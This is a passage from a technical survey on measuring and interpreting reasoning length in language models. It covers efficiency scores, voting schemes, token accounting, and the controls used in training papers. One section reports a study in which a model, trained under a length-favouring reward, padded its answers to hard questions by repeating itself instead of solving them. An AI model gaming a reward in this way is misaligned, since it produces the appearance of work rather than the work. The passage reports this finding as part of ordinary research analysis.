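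Papers on shortening reasoning often use the Accuracy-Efficiency Score, which comes from *O1-Pruner* (2025). It compares a new model with an old one using relative changes:

$$\Delta L = \frac{L_\text{old} - L_\text{new}}{L_\text{old}}, \qquad \Delta A = \frac{A_\text{new} - A_\text{old}}{A_\text{old}}$$

$$\text{AES} = \begin{cases}\Delta L + 3\,\Delta A & \text{if } \Delta A \ge 0\\ \Delta L - 5\,|\Delta A| & \text{if } \Delta A < 0\end{cases}$$

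*L* is mean length and *A* is accuracy. *ShorterBetter* (2025) explains the larger weight on accuracy losses as a practical preference for not making a model worse. Even so, halving the mean length offsets a 10% relative loss in accuracy, such as a drop from 80% to 72%.

The score can also be negative in both directions, so that whichever model someone starts with looks better than the other. Replacing A with B quadruples the length and raises accuracy by a third, which gives −3 + 1 = −2. Replacing B with A cuts the length by three quarters and accuracy by a quarter, which gives 0.75 − 1.25 = −0.5.

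The score also depends on the baseline. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) uses a simpler version of the score and compares its models with the untrained model and with one trained by ordinary GRPO. At two of the three model sizes, the GRPO-trained model scored below zero against the untrained model because its answers had grown so much longer. A new method could therefore score well against GRPO just by reversing that growth.

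Reporting only the best setting introduces a different bias. *OS-Pruner* (2026) reports each method at the stopping rule with the highest combined score, which favours methods that got a lucky result. Choosing the rule on separate questions would avoid this bias.

Du and colleagues subtract a penalty for length from accuracy:

$$\text{OckScore} = \text{accuracy in \%} - 10\,\ln\left(\frac{T}{10{,}000} + 1\right)$$

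B scores 74.1, A scores 58.2 and the guessing model scores 20.0, which is a much more sensible order than the simple ratio gives. For very long answers, doubling the length lowers the score by almost 7 points.

Du and colleagues chose the weight of 10 by judgement, partly because it ranks models they consider stronger above weaker ones. GPT-5.5 leads the leaderboard at medium effort with a score of 82.2, compared with 81.6 at extra high effort. With any weight below about 8.7, extra high effort would score higher than medium. Someone who needs the most accurate answers should use a different weight from someone who pays for millions of answers.

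### One long answer or several short ones

Extra tokens can go into one long attempt or into several shorter ones, with the most common answer taken as the final one. A fair comparison gives both methods the same total number of tokens.

Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, sampled 20 answers per question from four models. They then compared the shortest, a random and the longest answer to each question. These are the average accuracies on three mathematics competitions with 30 problems each:

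| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

This comparison leaves out unfinished answers, so the generation cap did not cause the gap. But long answers may be the ones that started badly, as with selection by failed steps. Harder questions still needed more reasoning. R1-Distill-32B averaged 5,300 thinking tokens on the third of the problems that were easiest for it and 15,700 on the hardest third.

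Hassid and colleagues turned the pattern into a method called short-*m*@*k*. The model starts *k* answers in parallel, stops all of them when the first *m* have finished reasoning, and takes a vote among those *m*. If *T*₍₁₎ is the shortest length, *T*₍₂₎ the next and so on, the cost is

$$C = \sum_{j=1}^{m} T_{(j)} + (k-m)\,T_{(m)}$$

The second term covers the answers that the method abandons. Suppose five answers would take 4,000, 6,000, 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 tokens to finish. An ordinary vote uses all 40,000 tokens. Taking the first answer to finish uses 20,000, because all five are 4,000 tokens long by then, and voting among the first three to finish uses 34,000. When the method takes the first answer, counting only that answer's 4,000 tokens would understate the total by a factor of five.

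With this accounting, taking the first answer to finish beat an ordinary vote at small budgets, up to about 45,000 thinking tokens per question for R1-Distill-32B and 100,000 for DeepSeek-R1-0528. At larger budgets, the ordinary vote did better for every model except Nemotron. Voting among the first three answers to finish beat an ordinary vote at every budget. The margin was about 2 points for QwQ at 80,000 tokens and 4 points for DeepSeek-R1-0528 at 100,000.

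Studies that compare parallel answers with one extended line of reasoning have conflicting results. Ghosal and colleagues found that voting among parallel answers beat forcing a model to keep reasoning, and *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that voting did better on AIME 2025, with three models. But *The Sequential Edge* (2025) found that having a model build on its earlier attempts beat parallel answers in 43 of 45 configurations. In the most extreme case, Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% on AIME 2025 with six attempts in sequence and 30.0% with six in parallel. A tight limit on the length of each attempt could produce such a gap, since a later attempt can finish work that an earlier one left incomplete.

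The task also matters. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Gemma 3 on long procedures that require many steps without error. Voting among direct answers helped only slightly and did far worse than written reasoning that used the same total number of tokens. When each step depends on the result of the previous one, the work can't be split among several short answers.

### Counting the tokens

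Evaluators should count failed and unfinished answers in both accuracy and length. In *SEER*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran R1-Distill-7B on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench with a cap of 16,384 tokens, and 52.7% of its answers hit the cap. Accuracy was 32.5% with an average of 10,500 tokens, or 3.1 percentage points per thousand tokens. If all the unfinished answers were wrong, dropping them would raise accuracy to about 69% and cut the average to about 3,900 tokens, which would increase the ratio to more than 17. A higher cap might not have helped much, since 86% of the unfinished answers across all the models they tested were stuck in repetitive loops.

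OckBench counts errors as wrong answers but leaves their tokens out of the average. This could make a model's answers look shorter than they are if its long answers are more likely to end in errors. GPT-5.4 strangely averaged 4,646 tokens on mathematics at low effort but only 659 at high effort, though this rule may not be the reason.

Right and wrong answers need separate length averages, because a model can lower its overall mean by stopping before it solves the problem. On CogniLoad, MiMo-7B-RL wrote the shortest answers of the 25 models, at 2,048 tokens, but only 6% of them were right.

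Different tokenizers can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Du and colleagues applied several tokenizers to one model's outputs and found that the token counts differed by at most 10%. Kaiser and colleagues got nearly the same ranking when they counted characters instead of tokens (correlation 0.98). Tokenizer differences could therefore explain a 5% gap but not a 26-fold one.

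The token count should also include everything the model writes after its reasoning ends, especially since some models resume reasoning after a forced stop. On HumanEval, another set of programming problems, gpt-oss-20b averaged 790 tokens, only 481 of them in its reasoning section. *BFS-PO* (2026) counts only the reasoning in one set of tests and adds the final answer in another, so readers can't compare the two sets of lengths directly.

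The evaluator should divide total right answers by total tokens, because averaging the ratio question by question gives too much weight to short correct answers. If a model answers one question correctly in 100 tokens and another in 10,000, the ratios are 10 and 0.1 right answers per thousand tokens, which average about 5. But the model produced two right answers in 10,100 tokens, or about 0.2 per thousand.

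Every score also needs a confidence interval. To estimate it, the evaluator can resample the questions many times with replacement, keeping all answers to a question together, and recompute the score each time. To compare two models, the evaluator should draw the same questions for both and look at the difference in scores. With 200 questions and an accuracy of 90%, the 95% interval is about 4 points either way, which casts doubt on many of the small differences on OckBench.

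### Why a better score does not identify padding

Suppose removing the checks from the invented model shortens its output by 60% and lowers its accuracy from 95.5% to 90%, a relative loss of 5.8%. The Accuracy-Efficiency Score is then 0.60 − 0.29 = +0.31, an improvement, even though the checks were useful.

Accuracy that stays level or rises is not enough either, if training has changed the model. In *Shorten After Youre Right*, Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles with and without length penalties:

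| Training | Accuracy | Final length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 79% | 2,632 |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty | 68% | 843 |
| ThinkPrune | 76% | 793 |
| Penalty added after ordinary training | 82% | 763 |
| Yuan and colleagues' penalty | 93% | 535 |

Their own penalty applies only to correct answers that are more than 200 tokens longer than the model needed, and only while accuracy is close to its best so far. The resulting model writes a fifth as much as the one trained without a penalty and solves many more puzzles, so it has learned to solve them better. The four penalised models all ended up with fairly short answers, but their accuracy ranged from 68% to 93%. This suggests that the result depends on how the answers were shortened, not only on how much of the original text was padding.

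*Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) halved the length of R1-Distill-7B's answers on AIME 2025 while accuracy rose from 37.3% to 38.4%. The paper attributes such results to the removal of redundant text, but the model may instead have learned a shorter method. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to delete the supposedly redundant text from the original model's traces and compare the effect on accuracy with that of random deletion.

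## Which controls reasoning-training papers use

Anyone with a finished model can cut its reasoning traces short or replace them with filler, but only the people who trained it have every checkpoint from training. They also write the papers that first explain why its answers got longer. The sample below contains thirteen such papers from 2025 and 2026. It is small, and the papers were chosen largely because they discuss length, so it cannot represent the whole field.

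### The coding rule

The coding covers ten controls: a length curve, separate lengths for right and wrong answers, a changed loss, a length sweep, accuracy at fixed token budgets, comparison within a question, truncation, deletion, filler, and length-controlled regression. The table also lists length penalties, because runs with and without a penalty can form a length sweep.

A control counts only if the paper uses it to explain why length changes or what the extra text does. A penalty that a developer adds to make a model cheaper does not count, even if others could learn something about length from the results. The table records only what the papers report, so a missing entry doesn't prove that the researchers never ran the test. It could be in an appendix or a later version.

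Most of the papers have appeared in earlier sections, but this one introduces four more. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies how the reward affects the length of reasoning. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains ten base models with the same simple reward for correct answers. *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) trains a small model to reason for the number of tokens stated in the prompt. *Magistral* (2025) describes a reasoning model from the French company Mistral.

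| Paper | Control | Used to interpret length? | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Length curve | Yes | Section 2.3 |
| *DAPO* | Length curve | Yes | Section 4.3 |
| *DAPO* | Changed loss | Yes | Section 3.3 |
| Yeo and colleagues | Length curve | Yes | Section 6.2 |
| Yeo and colleagues | Length sweep, by changing the reward | Yes | Section 4.3 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Length curve, with and without unfinished answers | Yes | Section 2.3 |
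| Liu and colleagues | Changed loss | Yes | Section 3.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | Right and wrong answers separately | Yes | Section 3.2, appendix D |
| Liu and colleagues | Accuracy at two token budgets | No, to compare models fairly | Appendix B |
| Liu and colleagues | Comparison within a question | No, to study self-reflection | Appendix D |
| Aggarwal and Welleck | Accuracy at fixed budgets | Yes | Section 5 |
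| Aggarwal and Welleck | Truncation | No, as a rival method | Section 5 |
| Liu, Yin and colleagues | Changed loss | Yes | Sections 1 and 4 |
| *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* | Length sweep | Yes | Comparison of trained policies |
| Arora and Zanette | Length sweep | No, to offer cheaper models | Section 5.3 |
| *Magistral* | Length penalty | No, to signal that the cutoff is near | Section 2.2.3 |
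| *Residual Advantage* | Right and wrong answers separately | Yes | Run with a penalty on correct answers only |
| *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* | Length curve | No, the paper leaves the cause open | Remarks on response length |
| Yuan and colleagues | Length penalties | No, to shorten reasoning | Logic-puzzle experiments |

### Tests of training and tests of traces

The researchers in this sample mostly interpret length by reporting length curves (five papers) and changing the training loss (three papers). One paper includes truncation as a rival method, and the table lists no use of deletion, filler or length-controlled regression. The studies in earlier sections that used these tests mostly examined finished models.

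The division isn't absolute. Kang and colleagues, for example, cut traces at successive candidate answers and then trained new models on the shortened versions. Aggarwal and Welleck also come close to combining the two approaches. They took a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and limited its length in two ways. One was the method from *s1*, which cuts the reasoning off at the budget. The other was reinforcement learning with the reward

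$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{answer is correct}] - 0.0003\,|n_{\text{requested}} - n_{\text{written}}|$$

With this reward, a correct answer that misses its target length by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, the trained model was 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than the original model with its reasoning cut off. A truncation test on the original model would therefore have greatly overestimated how many tokens a model of this size needs, though it would have correctly shown that the original model's own traces depended on the later text.

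The same paper directly measures how models perform at similar lengths, instead of predicting it with a length-controlled regression. On four mathematics benchmarks, a version of the reasoning model trained to stay under a maximum length scored 46.2% with an average of 720 tokens. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model of the same size without reasoning training, scored 41.0% with 752. About 5 points of the reasoning model's advantage therefore remained when it wrote no more than the other model. The two models differ in several stages of training, so the comparison doesn't show which stage produced those points.

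Liu and colleagues report accuracy at two generation caps, but only because some of the models they compare can't handle long texts. Raising the cap from 3,000 to 8,000 tokens increased R1-Distill-7B's average accuracy from 28.5% to 54.7%, but OpenReasoner-Zero-7B's only from 43.0% to 45.9%. R1-Distill-7B clearly needed more tokens to finish. Liu and colleagues didn't force an answer at 3,000 tokens, so the figures don't show how often R1-Distill-7B could already have answered correctly by then.

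They sampled 100 responses to each question from DeepSeek-R1-Zero and, within each question, compared the responses that reflected on their own reasoning with those that didn't. In nearly half of the cases, the reflective responses were no more accurate. But a model may reflect more when an attempt has gone badly, just as it may write a longer trace, so this is weak evidence that reflection is useless.

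Trainers' goals probably explain much of the pattern. They have a reason to test a new loss or penalty even if they don't care what length means, because it might improve the model. Truncating a trace doesn't improve anything by itself. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) adopts Aggarwal and Welleck's length rewards, with budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, for a different purpose: practical control over the cost of deployment. According to Arora and Zanette, the report on Kimi k1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also describes a length penalty used to shorten reasoning.

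### How trainers interpret length curves

DeepSeek-AI treats the increasing length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers as a sign that the model was learning to reason, and describes the increase as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". This is hard to reconcile with another part of *DeepSeek-R1*, which attributes a jump in length and accuracy to the higher cap on generation length. The company was more careful about length when it trained a model to score helpfulness for the later DeepSeek-R1. It collected 66,000 pairs of answers to non-reasoning questions and kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length, so that the scoring model would not learn to favour long ones.

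*DAPO* uses length more as a monitoring signal. It argues that longer answers give the model more room to explore, which lets training find and reinforce more complex reasoning. But it notes that length can stagnate or fall for long periods, and recommends checking it alongside validation accuracy to see whether a run is deteriorating. In *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, responses grew and then levelled off while the rewards rose. The report treats both trends as evidence of better skills and better responses. That may be correct, but the rewards alone support the conclusion, and the length curve adds little.

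Zeng and colleagues warn that length is a superficial measure, and add two others. The clip ratio is the share of answers cut off by the length limit, and the average stopped length is the average length of answers that ended normally. For most of their models, the clip ratio stayed below 5% while the average stopped length rose steadily. They conclude that most of the models show "a meaningful increase in response length".

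A low clip ratio rules out endless repetition as the main cause of longer responses, but a padded response can also end normally. If a model learns to solve a problem, restate the solution twice and stop, its clip ratio will be zero and the length of its completed responses will still grow.

Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o check the answers for backtracking, verification, setting subgoals, and enumerating cases. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from almost none of the answers to about half, while average accuracy rose from 27.6% to 49.6%. In Qwen2.5-32B, these behaviours barely changed, yet accuracy rose from 45.9% to 61.9%. Longer answers can therefore come with better scores with or without more checking. The labels show which kinds of text grew, but the researchers would have to remove that text to find out whether it helped.

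#### The generation cap as a hidden penalty

A limit on generated tokens can hold length down even when the reward has no length term. Yeo and colleagues took two models already trained to imitate long reasoning traces and trained them further with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Both models' answers grew until many exceeded the limit of about 16,000 tokens, and training accuracy fell. But the share of answers over the limit levelled off below 100%. Yeo and colleagues infer that the limit acts as an implicit length penalty, since an answer cut off before it is finished gets no reward.

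Two other papers changed how training treats unfinished or overlong answers. When *DAPO* left unfinished answers out of the update, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30% to 36%. *Olmo 3* found that answers were longer on average when the model did not train on overlong wrong ones. Generating the longer answers took more time than any the change saved, so training was not faster.

A length curve depends partly on the cap on response length and on how training treats answers that reach it. Many trainers also add a softer penalty just below the cap. In *DAPO*, this penalty grows to 1 over the last 4,096 tokens before the cap. *Magistral* uses the same form of penalty with a maximum of 0.1. A paper that presents length growth as spontaneous should report these settings alongside the curve.

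Raising the token limit doesn't always help. Yeo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with limits of about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens on the same number of samples, and the model with the 8,000-token limit did best. They suggest that a model needs more training to make use of a larger limit. Continuing the 16,000-token run would test this, because if they're right, its accuracy should eventually overtake the others.

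### Repetition under length rewards

Yeo and colleagues also give a clear example of training that rewards padding. Their reward function scores short right answers higher than long ones and penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones. They wanted to encourage the model to keep working when it had not yet solved the problem.

After enough training, the model began to lengthen its answers to hard questions by repeating itself instead of solving them, so anyone looking only at length would have concluded that it was reasoning more. The word "alternatively", which the researchers counted as a rough sign of trying another approach, became less common. They then repeated the training with a penalty for repeated sequences of words, and the new model wrote shorter traces and did better on the benchmarks. Because the runs differed only in this penalty, this is good evidence that the extra text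 had not been helping.

They also varied the reward itself. Length grew explosively when right answers earned more for being longer, as one would expect. It also grew when the reward for a right answer was low compared with the penalty for a wrong one. Yeo and colleagues explain this as learned caution. If *r* is the reward for a right answer and *c* the cost of a wrong one, giving an answer has a positive expected reward only if the chance *p* that it is right satisfies

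$$p > \frac{c}{r + c}$$

With *r* and *c* both equal to 1, the model gains on average by answering once it is more than 50% likely to be right. If *c* is 9, that threshold rises to 90%. The extra text the model writes before answering might be useful checking, or it might just delay a likely loss. An experimenter could tell these apart by forcing an answer at the point where the less cautious model would have stopped.

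Repetition also appears when the reward doesn't encourage length. In early experiments for *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025), about 10% of answers were extremely repetitive and abnormally long, so the researchers gave answers over the length limit a lower reward than ordinary wrong ones. *MR. Judge* (2025), which trained a model to judge other models' answers, found repeated outputs and reasoning that never ended. Giving no reward to responses over a length limit allowed the validation reward to rise again, and a limit of 1,024 tokens worked best.

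Higher accuracy is not enough to rule this out. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K rose from 21.2% to 75.0% and its answers became longer. But many of the answers ran into the length limit, and when the researchers read the responses, they found incoherent text in several languages. The reported score may come from a different point in the run than the most incoherent text. Even so, someone who looked only at the final score and the length curve could have concluded that Mistral had learned to reason for longer.

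Length penalties can also destabilise training, which affects how to interpret a sweep. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) notes that penalising length only in correct answers can make training more stable, but that the reason is still unclear. *Residual Advantage* found that such a penalty can let wrong answers grow longer.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, argue that when a length penalty lowers accuracy, the cause is often poor optimisation. They used the simplest penalty, cutting answers off at a limit, but changed other parts of the training, including reward normalisation and question selection. Their models wrote over 70% less and were more accurate than earlier models trained for efficiency. A fall in accuracy at short lengths may therefore come from the training method rather than from a need for more tokens.

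In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), training without a length penalty already made responses more efficient, as it did in the runs by Arora and Zanette. Adding the penalty shortened responses further while preserving accuracy.

### Testing checkpoints during training

Trainers regularly save copies of a model, called checkpoints. Running a truncation test on each checkpoint could show when the extra text became useful or redundant, which neither a length curve nor a test of the finished model can do.

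Suppose an early checkpoint averages 3,000 tokens per answer and solves 50% of a fixed set of problems, while a late one averages 9,000 and solves 70%. The experimenter stops the late model after 3,000 tokens and forces an answer:

| Late model's accuracy at 3,000 tokens | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 68% | Training mostly improved the first 3,000 tokens, and the rest adds little |
| 50% | The late model needs its longer traces to do better than the early one |
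| 30% | The late model takes longer to reach answers the early one found quickly |

The last result is easy to misread without the early checkpoint. A truncation test of the late model alone would show that the text after 3,000 tokens raises accuracy by 40 points, so none of that text would look like padding. Comparing the two checkpoints shows that part of the growth in length may come from slower or wordier reasoning. The late model may also have changed its method, for example by planning first and calculating later, so the experimenter should read some of the traces.

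A truncation test needs little computing power compared with training. At each training step, *DAPO* samples 16 answers to each of 512 questions. If those 8,192 answers average 5,000 tokens, that is about 41 million tokens. A test with 200 questions, four traces per question, ten cuts per trace and four forced answers of 30 tokens at each cut would generate about 5 million tokens, including the full traces. Running it every 100 steps would add roughly 0.1% to the number of generated tokens. Processing the partial traces would take additional computing power.

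Filler also takes little compute because the model only has to read it. Resampling takes much more. At an average of 2,500 tokens each, the 14,400 continuations that Bogdan and colleagues needed for a typical trace would total 36 million tokens, nearly as many as a whole training step. A changed loss or a length sweep takes even more compute, since each version needs a full training run. Compute therefore can't explain why the papers in the sample use changed losses more often than truncation.

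Storing copies of a large model for later testing can be a problem. DeepSeek-R1-Zero has 671 billion parameters, so each copy takes up about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. DeepSeek-AI replaced its reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps during the 10,400-step training run, which would have provided 26 convenient points for testing. Storing a copy from each point would take about 35 terabytes, but the trainers could instead run the tests immediately and keep only the results.

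Making the results comparable across checkpoints is harder. An early checkpoint may give forced answers in the wrong format more often. Its correct traces also come mostly from easy questions, while a later checkpoint solves harder ones too. The experimenter should use the same questions throughout and report results separately for those that both checkpoints can solve. They should also measure each checkpoint's accuracy without reasoning, because training may improve that as well.

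Zeng and colleagues come closest to this design in the sample. Every five training steps, they evaluated their models on six mathematics benchmarks, recording accuracy, the clip ratio and the average stopped length. They also tracked the four reasoning behaviours during training. These measurements revealed the problem with Mistral-7B, but they don't show whether the models need the traces. The team could have tested this on the same questions and checkpoints by cutting the traces at a few points and forcing an answer at each.

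### A revised explanation and a confirmed one

SimpleRL-Zero, an early attempt to reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that its answers got shorter before they got longer. SimpleRL-Zero suggested that the model was switching from long answers containing code to shorter ones in ordinary language.

Yeo and colleagues tested whether a switch between code and ordinary language explained the early drop in answer length. They used the same setup with their own program for checking answers, and separated the answers that contained code from those that did not. The answers in ordinary language were longer, and both kinds became shorter at the start, so a switch between them couldn't explain the drop. The share of answers with code also rose again later in the run.

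Their results also cast doubt on the later growth. Length never exceeded its starting value, and while it was rising, the policy was moving back toward the base model. Yeo and colleagues suspect that the penalty for departing from the base model was restoring its original, longer style. Words such as "recheck" and "alternatively" did not become notably more common, although accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.0% to 77.4%. The evidence against the first explanation is strong, but the evidence for their alternative is a correlation between length and closeness to the base model. Repeating the run without the penalty would test it.

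It is less clear whether the interpretation of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's own length curve has changed. Liu and colleagues showed that GRPO's loss can lengthen wrong answers, and they found self-reflection in the base model before any reinforcement learning. But they also measured answers to 500 MATH questions before and after training, excluding answers cut off by the length limit. Right and wrong answers both became about eight times as long, with right answers growing from an average of 621 characters to 4,965 and wrong ones from 1,039 to 8,206.

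The loss bias favours short right answers, so it does not directly explain why right answers lengthened as much as wrong ones. The habit of writing long answers to hard questions may have spread to easier ones, or more of the trained model's right answers may be to hard questions. The extra length could also be useful reasoning. The formula in the main text of *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't show a division by answer length, so it doesn't establish whether the training code had the bias.

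*DAPO* (March 2025) attributed part of the growth in length to GRPO's averaging within each answer, an explanation that has held up better. It showed that length grew more slowly with a new loss, but didn't report how much of the removed text was repetition. Four days later, Liu and colleagues also reported less growth with a corrected loss. In 2026, Liu, Yin and colleagues confirmed that the loss can affect length, although they consider GRPO's own bias slight.
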